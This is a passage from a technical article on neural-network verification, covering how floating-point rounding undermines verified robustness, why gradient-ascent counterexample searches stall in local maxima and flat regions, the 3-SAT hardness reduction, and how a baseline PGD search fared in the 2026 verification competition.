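as an example. The exact answer is 1. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, and the result is 0. In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, the result is 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 also gives 1, even in single precision. If a property fails when this sum exceeds 0.5, the same weights and the same input break it on one machine and satisfy it on another.

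An ONNX file doesn't determine a network's exact output, because the format doesn't prescribe the order of the operations. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel and may change the order from one run to the next, so a single machine can give different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the output as a set of possible values and count the property as true only if all of them are safe.

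Rounding can also create a violation that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic. The function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of S-shaped "sigmoid" functions because it takes less computation, never decreases as $x$ rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286.

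They also give some evidence of how often rounding matters for counterexamples from real verifiers. They translated two groups of networks from the 2022 competition into C code that fixes every operation, then reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. Of 208 problems with a reported counterexample, 206 still had one that worked. The other two had five and six reported counterexamples, none of which worked in the C code. Those points may have passed only because of the tolerance. These networks are small, with at most 14 inputs, so the share of problems affected could well be different for large image classifiers, which add up far more numbers.

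### Counterexamples to verified networks

A borderline point is rare by accident, but someone who looks for one can find it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that a network misclassifies although a verifier has declared it robust there. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory but whose solver computes in double precision. For each image, they proceeded in three steps:

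1. They dimmed the image until the verifier could only just confirm that the network was robust around it. Dimming it by up to another ten-millionth made the verdict change.
2. They used the verifier to find the point in the box where the true class had the smallest lead.
3. They added random noise of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that point, clipped the result back into the box, and kept it if the lead shrank. They repeated this up to 1,000 times over the whole image.

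They used noise in the last step because the gradient doesn't predict how the computed scores change at this scale. When they changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, no neuron switched on or off, so the scores should have changed linearly, but the computed scores changed erratically.

The experiment covered 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the networks' convolutions (layers that apply the same small set of weights all over an image). All five come with PyTorch. The numbers of images with a successful attack were:

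| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the easiest to attack. Many of the failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time before finding a point close enough to the boundary. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the remaining lead was below 0.00000083. In 18 of those, the implementation misclassified the verifier's point before any noise was added.

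In the hardest successful case, the lead started at 0.00032. Rounding may not explain all of the loss of that lead, since 1,000 rounds of noise can move a pixel by up to 0.0002. The images are also atypical, because Jia and Rinard dimmed each one to the edge of what the verifier could prove. The results therefore don't estimate how often a verified property fails by chance. They show that *unsat* from such a verifier doesn't exclude a violation in the running code.

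Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed safety margin guarantees robustness, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors. Such a margin might mean proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, or requiring a minimum lead in score. They built a network whose last layers multiply a tiny difference by ten million, so an error in the seventh decimal place becomes a difference of about 1 in the final score. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, which all the verifiers they tested missed. Both constructions need an attacker who designs the weights, so they matter when a network comes from an untrusted supplier.

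### Keeping the input inside the box

Rounding can also push the input out of the box. Suppose a coordinate has the upper bound 0.1. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.10000000149, so a search that clips to it places the point about 1.5 billionths outside the box. The point still passes if the check also reads the bound in single precision, because both numbers round the same way. If the check reads the bound in double precision, a rule with no input tolerance rejects the counterexample.

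Rounding often puts a point slightly outside the input box because clipping sets coordinates exactly to their bounds. If each bound is as likely to round outwards as inwards, a corner of a five-input box has a 1 in 32 chance of staying inside. Double precision makes the error much smaller but doesn't remove it, since the double-precision version of 0.1 is also slightly larger than 0.1.

Rounding the bounds inwards before the search removes the excess. The upper bound becomes the largest representable number that doesn't exceed it, and the lower bound becomes the smallest that isn't below it. For an upper bound of 0.1 in single precision, that is about 0.099999994. The search loses a sliver about 6 billionths wide, which can only matter if every counterexample lies in it. Jia and Rinard's program does this for every pixel. It starts just outside the allowed change and moves one representable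 number at a time towards the original pixel value, until the difference is within the limit in both single and double precision.

If a property fixes a coordinate at exactly 0.1, rounding the bounds inward leaves no single-precision number between them, so the tool has to write that coordinate to the counterexample file as the decimal 0.1. If the search works on the unit cube, converting the point back to the original units rounds it again, so the tool should clip it once more after the conversion.

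### Exact arithmetic or the deployed code

Whether a borderline violation is real depends on what the property is about. If the property concerns the network as a mathematical function, exact arithmetic can show whether the violation is real. Every single-precision number is a whole number times a power of two, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program using exact fractions can compute $g$ at a given point without rounding. This takes little time for one point and a network as small as those of ACAS Xu. Using exact arithmetic for a whole proof is much harder, and Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough.

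If the property concerns the aircraft, a violation is real only if the code on board produces the unsafe output. Szász and colleagues note that a search for adversarial examples applies to the deployed network only if it runs the deployed implementation. To confirm a violation, it's enough to run the ascent on a graphics card and repeat the final check in the deployed code, several times if the order of operations can vary. But a search that doesn't run the deployed code can miss points that fail only there.

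Jia and Rinard describe a way to make a network's floating-point results match exact arithmetic. If all the weights and the values passed between layers are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the product of those step sizes is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, then rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error completely. The network has to be trained in this form, and researchers have studied such training much less than ordinary training.

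For an ordinary network, the simplest protection is to keep increasing $g$ after it first becomes positive. The earlier loop returns the first point that passes, which often lies just past the boundary. A few more steps take little computation and may give a margin too large for any change in the order of operations to reverse. In single precision, a sum of $n$ products is off by at most about $n \times 6 \times 10^{-8}$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For the 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu layer, that is about 3 parts in a million per layer, though later layers can enlarge the error. If $g$ can't rise that far, the search should still keep the point and check it exactly, because a narrow violation may be the only one in the box.

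## Why does the search get stuck in local maxima?

Each step of the ascent uses only the slope of $g$ at the current point. The neurons active at that point determine the slope, so it doesn't reflect neurons that would switch on elsewhere in the box. A run can therefore end where every small move lowers $g$, or where no small move changes it, even if a counterexample exists farther away.

### When a step changes nothing

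A point $x$ is fixed if the update returns it unchanged, so that $\mathrm{clip}(x + \alpha \nabla g(x)) = x$. Clipping treats each coordinate separately, so this happens exactly when every coordinate $i$ meets one of these conditions:

- $\partial g / \partial x_i = 0$
- $x_i = u_i$ and $\partial g / \partial x_i > 0$
- $x_i = l_i$ and $\partial g / \partial x_i < 0$

The search gets stuck at a point where each partial derivative is either zero or pushes its coordinate against a bound it has already reached. This condition doesn't depend on the step size, so changing the step size can't free the search. Stepping by the sign of the gradient instead of the raw gradient doesn't help either, because both have the same fixed points.

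If no neuron's input is zero at $x$ and no two margins tie there, $g$ is affine around $x$, so a small allowed move $s$ changes $g$ by $\sum_i s_i\, \partial g / \partial x_i$. If $x$ is also a fixed point of the search, $\partial g / \partial x_i$ can be positive only where $x_i$ is at its upper bound and can't increase, and negative only where $x_i$ is at its lower bound and can't decrease. No term in the sum can then be positive, so $x$ is a local maximum.

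At a kink, the search can get stuck at a point that is not a local maximum. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ rises everywhere, but software returns a slope of 0 at $x = 0$, so a run that starts there stays there. The search can also step away from a local maximum at a kink. In the earlier toy problem with margins $v - 1 + 3u$ and $v - 1 - 3u$, the highest point is $u = 0$, $v = 1.2$. The gradient there is $(3, 1)$ or $(-3, 1)$, depending on which margin the software uses, so the next step leaves the maximum.

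### Where local maxima lie

When $g$ is a single margin, it is affine on each linear region. When $g$ is a minimum or maximum of several margins, we can cut each region further where two margins are equal, so that one margin determines $g$ on each piece. Either way, the box divides into flat-sided pieces on which $g$ is affine.

A strict local maximum is a point that is higher than every other nearby point of the box. It must be a vertex of every piece that contains it. Suppose $x$ is not a vertex of some piece. The piece then contains a short segment centred on $x$, from $x - d$ to $x + d$. Because $g$ is affine there,

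$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(x-d) + g(x+d)\big)$$

and at least one end of the segment is as high as $x$. However short the segment is, this remains true, so $x$ isn't a strict local maximum.

With $n$ inputs, a vertex lies on at least $n$ flat boundaries. Each boundary is a face of the box, a tie between margins, or a surface where some neuron's input is zero. In the toy problem, the tie $u = 0$ meets the face $v = 1.2$ at the maximum. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so at least five boundaries must meet. A five-input network with a single hidden layer of 300 neurons would have 300 neuron boundaries, 10 faces and, if $g$ were one margin, no ties. Any five of these 310 boundaries meet in at most one vertex, so there are at most about 23 billion candidates. Deeper networks can have more candidates because their boundaries bend where they cross those of earlier layers.

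The two-neuron network used earlier has few enough vertices to list. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ cuts its box into a pentagon and a triangle:

| Vertex | $y$ | Local maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | Yes |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1.5 | No |
| (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | −2 | No |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | Yes, and a counterexample |

At $(0,0)$, both coordinates are at their lower bounds and $y$ falls as either one rises, so the point is a strict local maximum. Runs end there because the first neuron is inactive below the line. If it were active, its output weight of 6 would reverse the gradient.

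### Flat areas

A network can also have areas where the gradient is exactly zero. Take the box $[0,1]$ and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8) - 0.1$$

where $y$ above 0 is unsafe. Every $x$ above 0.9 is a counterexample. Below 0.8 the neuron is inactive, $y$ is −0.1 everywhere, and a run doesn't move at all. These points count as local maxima because nothing nearby is higher, but nothing nearby is lower either.

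When the gradient is zero, restarting from a new point can help, but changing the step size can't, because any multiple of zero is zero. One start in five lies above 0.8 and leads to a counterexample, so 14 random starts give a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling without ascent needs 29 samples for the same chance. Failed runs take little computation because the search can stop each one as soon as the whole gradient is zero.

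The gradient vanishes like this in a deep network only if every path from the inputs to the output passes through an inactive neuron, or if the contributions of the active paths cancel. That is probably rare in an ACAS Xu network, which has 50 neurons in each hidden layer. More often, the gradient omits only the few neurons that matter for the counterexample, as in the two-neuron network.

### Ridges, and when a smaller step helps

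In the toy problem with two margins, steps of 0.1 kept crossing the ridge at $u = 0$ and never found a counterexample, although steps a tenth as long did. How short the steps must be follows from a standard argument about concave functions, such as a minimum of margins on one linear region. Let $x^*$ be the highest point, $g^*$ its value and $G$ the largest length of the gradient. Concavity gives $\nabla g(x) \cdot (x^* - x) \ge g^* - g(x)$, and clipping never moves a point farther from $x^*$. After one raw step from $x$ to $x'$,

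$$\lVert x' - x^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert x - x^* \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,\big(g^* - g(x)\big) + \alpha^2 G^2$$

As long as $g(x)$ is more than $\alpha G^2/2$ below the peak, each step brings the search closer to $x^*$, so the best value found eventually comes within about $\alpha G^2/2$ of the peak. In the toy problem, $G^2 = 10$ and $g^* = 0.2$, so any step size below 0.04 finds a counterexample. With a step size of 0.1, the formula gives a maximum shortfall of 0.5, and the actual shortfall was 0.45.

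Sign steps have no such guarantee. Take the box $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ and the margins

$$a = 2u - v - 0.5, \qquad b = 2v - u - 0.5$$

Both margins are 0.5 at $(1,1)$, and both rise along the diagonal $u = v$. Their gradients are $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so the sign steps are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which are opposites. From $(0.2, 0.1)$, the search moves back and forth across the diagonal. However short the steps are, $u + v$ stays at 0.3, where $g$ is at most −0.35. Raw gradient steps make progress because one step along each gradient adds up to a move in the direction $(1, 1)$. Adam also makes progress because its running average of the two gradients points along the diagonal.

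A run's behaviour gives some indication of what has stopped it:

| Cause | Behaviour | Effect of a smaller step |
|---|---|---|
| Local maximum at a corner of the box | Stops moving, though the gradient isn't zero | None |
| Local maximum inside the box | Alternates around the peak | Gets closer to the same peak |
| Flat area | Stops moving, with a zero gradient | None |
| Ridge | Alternates, while $g$ rises slowly or not at all | Lets raw steps climb to the top of the ridge |

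A well-studied remedy for smooth functions is to move the point randomly whenever the gradient becomes small. Tong and colleagues point out that the gradient of a ReLU network does not gradually shrink in this way near a local maximum.

### Why no quick search can always succeed

A better local search would avoid some of these failures, but any fast method has limits. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

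With 1 for true and 0 for false, affine layers and ReLUs can evaluate such a formula:

- "Not $x$" is $1 - x$.
- A clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which is 1 if any literal is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- The clauses are all true when the $n$ clause outputs add up to $n$.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and the proof has to exclude those. Katz and colleagues required

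$$\max(0,\, \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \epsilon) \le \epsilon$$

for a tiny $\epsilon$, which was meant to keep $x$ close to 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues noticed that every $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition. The mistake matters. If every input is 0.5, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause output is 1, and even a formula that no assignment satisfies appears to have a solution. Manino and colleagues use the condition $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$ instead, which holds only at 0 and 1.

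The theorem still holds. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. In an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they wrote that there was reason to doubt the proofs but not the claim.

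Any 3-SAT formula can be translated into a network. If ascent could always find an existing counterexample with a number of steps and restarts polynomial in the size of the network, it could therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false. A search that succeeded only with high probability would be almost as surprising. The same limit applies to more thorough local searches. Tong and colleagues describe a method by Perakis and Tsiourvas that finds the exact best point across all the linear regions touching the current one, then repeats from there. It too stops when no adjoining region contains a better point.

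NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow, and the translation from 3-SAT uses one input per variable. With five inputs and one hidden layer, the number of vertices grows only as the fifth power of the number of neurons, so a program could in principle check them all in polynomial time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular property of the ACAS Xu networks is hard to refute.

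### A 3-SAT formula as a network

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition uses this translation to test whether verifiers give wrong answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, it contains 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each formula has $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, where $v$ is between 2 and 100 and $c$ is between $v$ and $5v$. The corresponding network has $v$ inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ neurons, and two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A counterexample is an input for which $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$, and one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

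Take three variables and the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each clause rules out one assignment: $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ respectively. The other five assignments satisfy the formula. One neuron per clause computes how far the clause is from being true:

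$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1)$$

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - x_1 - 1)$$

When each input is 0 or 1, $h_j$ is 1 if clause $j$ is false and 0 if it is true. The output $y_1 = 1 - h_1 - h_2 - h_3$ is therefore 1 only if every clause is true.

The other six neurons, two per variable, reject inputs that are not 0 or 1:

$$y_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_k - 1)\big)$$

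Each term equals $x_k$ up to 0.5 and $1 - x_k$ above it, so it is the distance from $x_k$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some values:

| Input | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Counterexample |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fails, as the first clause is false |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | Fails, as the inputs are not 0 or 1 |

The network has $c + 2v = 9$ hidden neurons. The benchmark formulas give networks with up to 100 inputs and 700 hidden neurons, which are still small compared with typical image classifiers.

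### How $y_2$ turns the corners into traps

Both conditions must hold at once, so the violation function is

$$g = \min(y_1 - 1,\; -y_2)$$

Neither part can be positive, so the search has to accept $g = 0$ as a violation. Because $y_2$ is zero only at corners of the box, the counterexamples are isolated corners. Uniform random sampling will almost never hit such a corner, but clipping can put a run exactly on one.

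Either condition is easy to meet alone, and the difficulty comes from combining them. The function $y_1$ is concave, so every local maximum is global, and it reaches 1 at the centre of the box. The function $-y_2$ reaches its maximum of 0 at every corner, and the ascent goes to the nearest corner.

Divide the box into eight smaller cubes, each containing the points nearest to one corner. In the cube around $(0,0,0)$, where the first clause is false, let $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The neurons $h_2$ and $h_3$ are inactive there, and $y_2 = s$, so

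$$g = \min(s - 1,\; -s)$$

This is highest at $s = 0.5$, where $g = -0.5$. Below that value, the gradient is $(1,1,1)$, because moving away from the corner makes the clause less false. Above it, the gradient is $(-1,-1,-1)$, because $y_2$ moves the inputs back toward the corner. From $(0.3, 0.2, 0.2)$ with a step size of 0.05, $s$ goes from 0.7 to 0.55 to 0.4, then alternates between 0.55 and 0.4. A smaller step only brings $g$ closer to −0.5. The run ends just inside the corner, where the two margins are equal. The points with $s = 0.5$ form a triangle, and only its three vertices, such as $(0.5, 0, 0)$, have points with higher $g$ nearby.

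The cubes around $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ work the same way. In the other five cubes, $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$ is never more than $y_2$, so the gradient of $-y_2$ leads to the corner, which is a counterexample. With short steps, the search succeeds from 5/8 of starting points. Rounding a random point to its nearest corner and evaluating that corner succeeds just as often, so on this formula the ascent is no better than guessing assignments.

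Something similar holds for 3-SAT formulas of any size. Take a corner where some clause is false, and let $T$ be the total distance of that clause's three variables from the corner. Within the corner's cube, the clause's neuron is at least $1 - T$, so $y_1 - 1 \le T - 1$, while $-y_2 \le -T$. The smaller of $T - 1$ and $-T$ is at most −0.5, so $g$ is at most −0.5 everywhere in the cube. Any path from there to a counterexample has to take some variable past 0.5, where that variable alone adds 0.5 to $y_2$. The same is true between any two corners, so no continuous path from one assignment to another keeps $g$ above −0.5.

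At a random start, each variable contributes 1/4 to $y_2$ on average, and each clause neuron averages 1/24. With at most five clauses per variable, $y_2$ therefore averages $v/4 = 6v/24$, while the clause neurons add up to at most $5v/24$ on average. The margin $-y_2$ is thus usually the smaller one at first, and the run moves toward the nearest corner before the clauses have any influence. Later the clauses can take over and push a variable that appears in several false clauses past 0.5, so on larger formulas the ascent does more than round the random start to the nearest corner. But if only one assignment of 100 variables works, a random corner is the right one with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the search would have to do vastly better than that.

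Using DNNF's violation function instead changes how the search gets stuck but doesn't prevent it. The search then minimizes a sum of shortfalls, with a target of zero, and here that sum is $(1 - y_1) + y_2$. Around $(0,0,0)$, it equals $(1 - s) + s = 1$ wherever $s \le 1$. The gradients of the two terms cancel, so five-sixths of the cube is a flat area where runs don't move. Runs from the remaining sixth move towards the corner and stop when they reach the flat area.

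### Similar final losses across restarts

The networks in SAT ReLU are artificial, and ascent often does much better on networks trained on real data. The best-known evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found that runs from different starting points near an image end at similar loss values, with no extreme outliers in 100,000 restarts. The local maxima were far apart, and the loss dropped along the straight line between them, so the runs had found many separate peaks. If runs also ended at similar values for a safety property, a few failed runs would be good evidence that none would succeed.

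But the experiment only measured peaks that ascent reached. If ascent leads to a higher peak from a fraction $p$ of the box, 100,000 random starts all miss that peak with probability $(1-p)^{100000}$. This is 37% when $p$ is 1 in 100,000, and still about 5% when $p$ is 3 in 100,000. We would also expect similar final values from a hard formula in SAT ReLU, where nearly every run ends in a trap.

There are examples on trained networks too. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examined four CIFAR-10 images where PGD failed with 200 steps and 20 restarts but MultiTargeted, the attack with a separate run for each wrong class, found a counterexample. The loss was fairly smooth around these images, but over a large part of the box its slope did not lead PGD toward the counterexample. The images were chosen because PGD had failed on them, so they show that ordinary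 ascent can miss a counterexample on a smooth-looking loss surface, but not how often this happens.

### Theorems about random networks

Gradient steps provably find adversarial examples in networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output weights are +1 or −1 at random. In this setting, an adversarial example is a nearby input for which the output has the opposite sign. Daniely and Schacham had already shown that gradient descent finds one in ReLU networks with fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single step is enough, and extended the result to much wider networks with smooth activation functions.

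For a network with $d$ inputs, the theorem applies to an input vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, at which the output is about 1 or −1. A step of length about 1 along the gradient is enough to change the sign. With 10,000 inputs, that step is 1% of the vector's length. The slope must therefore be about 1 and stay roughly the same over the whole step, so the network is almost linear along this path. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader class of activation functions. As the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, the relative size of the step shrinks to zero and the probability of a sign change approaches 1. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies the same question for ReLU networks with more layers.

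We can infer little about rare counterexamples from these theorems. The output weights are random signs, so the output is as likely to be positive as negative at any input point. On average, the output therefore has the "wrong" sign at half of all points, whereas a safety property may fail only in a tiny part of its box. The theorems also concern networks with many inputs, so they don't directly apply to a network with five. Training makes the weights depend on one another, unlike the random weights in the theorems. Training against attacks also removes the counterexamples that gradient steps find most easily, as Zhou and colleagues did on purpose for SoundnessBench.

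Even with random weights, a sign change is much easier to find than the highest output in the box. The networks that Tong and colleagues tested were also random, and plain ascent still seems to have got stuck in local maxima. If a safety property's unsafe set contained only the most extreme outputs, the search would have to get past such maxima, and the theorems about sign changes don't cover that case.

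## How many of the existing counterexamples does it find?

In the 2026 verification competition, a plain PGD search refuted 740 of the 765 violated properties (97%) in four benchmarks of small ReLU networks. However, 662 of those 740 came from one easy benchmark, and the search refuted only 76% of the violated properties in the other three. On a fifth benchmark, designed to defeat PGD, the search found no counterexamples, while the best tool refuted 45 properties.

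These figures count problems, meaning pairs of a network and a property, not individual counterexamples.

### SuperSimple's results on small networks

SuperSimple, the competition's baseline verifier, uses the plain PGD search. When the search finds no counterexample, SuperSimple computes bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds can prove a property but never refute one, so every counterexample it reports comes from PGD. None of the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition was a baseline of this kind, so there is no comparable figure for that year.

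Teams in the competition choose between machines of equal cost. SuperSimple ran on 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics card, while ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one. The results below come from Ladner and colleagues. The time limits for the last three benchmarks are averages calculated from each benchmark's total time.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Time limit (seconds) | Problems | Violated | Refuted by SuperSimple |
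|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 116 | 186 | 47 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 20 | 1,080 | 662 | 662 |
| cersyve (controllers) | 2 to 6 | about 90 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 2 to 100 | about 100 | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | about 600 | 32 | 12 | No result |

Two tools, α,β-CROWN and the runner-up Vibecheck, decided every problem in all five benchmarks without a penalty, so the number of violated problems is exact if their proofs are correct. A few of the refutations may be borderline because of the competition's output tolerance.

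### The nine ACAS Xu misses

The competition's list of ACAS Xu problems appears to run through the properties in order, which shows where the search failed:

| Property | Violated | Refuted by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 32 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The search found the six violations of properties 3 and 4 in less than 0.3 seconds each. They occur on the three networks that Katz and colleagues excluded from these properties. The search missed the only violation of property 7, whose box covers nearly the whole input space, and the only violation of property 8, which Reluplex took 11 hours to find.

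SuperSimple's search seems to have stopped after roughly six seconds, with 110 seconds of the time limit left. Its slowest success came after 6.1 seconds, and its first proofs, which it attempts only once the search has failed, came after about 6.5. Six of the 38 successes took more than four seconds, so the search was still finding counterexamples shortly before it ended. A longer search would probably have found some of the nine counterexamples SuperSimple missed.

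The PGD search in n2v, a Python toolbox from Vanderbilt University, also refuted 38 of the 47 problems, each within 0.3 seconds. Each tool refuted three problems that the other missed, so together they refuted 41. If the misses depended only on the networks, both searches should have missed the same problems, so some of the difference must come from the settings or the random starting points.

α,β-CROWN refuted all 47, each in about half a second or less. The ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks documents for this tool uses 10,000 restarts, and if the competition entry used something similar, then PGD with enough starts may find most of what SuperSimple missed. The results don't record which part of α,β-CROWN found each counterexample, so this is only a guess.

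### Why safeNLP and cersyve were easy

SuperSimple was one of only three tools to find a counterexample to each of the 662 violated properties in the safeNLP benchmark. The benchmark's designers had trained its two networks against PGD attacks, which should remove the counterexamples that are easiest to find, yet 61% of the properties are still violated.

Each of these networks has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two output scores, so the violation function is a single margin. The search doesn't have to satisfy several inequalities at once or make a choice between rival classes that could mislead it. Each box also has to contain every rewording of a sentence, so it can be fairly large. None of this applies to a property with several margins, such as property 3 of ACAS Xu.

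The cersyve networks come from control engineering. Each one combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a safety certificate, which is a function meant to show that the system never enters a dangerous state. The property has to hold over the whole bounded state space, not just near one input. SuperSimple refuted all six violated problems in under four seconds each. Six is a small sample, and a search that misses a third of such problems would still refute all six almost 9% of the time.

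### SAT ReLU and the 14 penalised answers

SAT ReLU, which encodes logic formulas as networks, was the hardest of the four for SuperSimple, which refuted 34 of the 50 violated problems (68%). Many of the formulas are probably small, which may explain why the rate is this high even though false assignments act as traps for gradient ascent. A random assignment makes a clause of three different variables true with probability 7/8, so a random formula with 20 clauses holds for about 7% of assignments on average, and one with 200 clauses for about 2.5 in a trillion. A search with a few dozen restarts could solve most of the small satisfiable formulas even if each run only picked a random assignment.

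SuperSimple also gave 14 answers that the organisers penalised. The penalty count combines invalid counterexamples with false proofs, so it doesn't show whether the search was at fault. If all 14 were points just beside a satisfying assignment, PGD had at least come close on 48 of the 50 formulas. That could happen because the counterexamples are isolated corners of the box, and a single coordinate of 0.001 instead of 0 exceeds the tolerance. Rounding every coordinate to 0 or 1 before submission would fix such an error. If the 14 were false proofs, they wouldn't show how close the search came.

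### TLL Verify Bench

SuperSimple doesn't appear in the results for TLL Verify Bench, whose networks compute minima and maxima of many linear functions. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every problem. The networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, which may have been too much for a tool without a graphics card, so the missing result isn't evidence that PGD fails on them. n2v found counterexamples for all 12 violated problems although it proved none of the other 20, so the counterexamples can't have been very hard to find.

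The way the designers wrote the properties also helps a search. Each network has one output, and each property compares it with a random number. The designers chose that number to be about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range, and they picked the direction of the inequality at random. If the number falls inside the range, some inputs violate the property whichever way the inequality points. If it falls outside, either every input violates the property or none does. About three-quarters of the problems should therefore be violated, and the designers describe the benchmark as biased towards violations. Only 12 of the 32 problems in the 2026 competition were violated, so the bias is hard to see there. But a property that fails may well do so on a large part of the box.

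### Larger networks

On larger image and malware classifiers, SuperSimple refuted nearly as many problems as the best tools. Here the true number of violations is often uncertain, because no tool decided every problem. It can't exceed the number of problems minus the number of proofs, which gives the upper limit in the last column:

| Benchmark | Refuted by SuperSimple | Most refuted by one tool | Upper limit on violated problems |
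|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| ReluSplitter (mixed) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| CORA (small images) | 126 | 127 | 155 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 33 | 33 | 73 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 35 | 39 | 61 |

For the first two benchmarks, PGD's success rate is exactly 100%. For CIFAR-100, it could be between 45% and 100%, depending on how many of the 40 undecided problems are violated. The range is 57% to 90% for TinyImageNet and 81% to 99% for CORA.

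ReluSplitter includes altered copies of networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. The alteration makes proofs harder without changing the function the network computes. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold but refuted all 24 that fail. The alteration should not make a gradient search harder, because the altered network has the same values of $g$ as the original and the same slopes away from kinks.

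Another benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, consists of image classifiers trained to make robustness provable. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each refuted 11 of its 60 problems. Vibecheck refuted at least one that the other two missed, so at least 12 have counterexamples.

Across the whole regular track of the competition, SuperSimple refuted 1,007 problems and α,β-CROWN refuted 1,182. Seven of the 13 tools refuted fewer than SuperSimple, including NeuralSAT and NNV, which finished well ahead of it overall. SuperSimple's weakness was in proving properties, where it proved 544 compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

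### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, contains networks designed to resist PGD search, unlike most of the networks behind the competition figures. It tests verifiers, because a verifier that claims to have proved a property with a known counterexample must have a bug. The networks need to resist PGD because a verifier runs its proof procedure only if its own PGD search misses the counterexample.

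Each network classifies random points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates between −1 and 1 into two classes, with labels also assigned at random. A box around each point extends 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. Each network has 20 boxes, and in each of ten, Zhou and colleagues pick a random point $x^*$ near a corner to be the counterexample. They then train the network towards two conflicting goals.

The first goal is to misclassify $x^*$, but only just. If $g$ is the score of the wrong class minus that of the right one, the loss for this goal is the average over the ten points of

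$$\max\big(0,\; 0.01 - g(x^*)\big)$$

This loss is zero once $g(x^*)$ reaches 0.01, so making the mistake larger does not reduce the loss further. Cross-entropy would keep pushing $g(x^*)$ up, which would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

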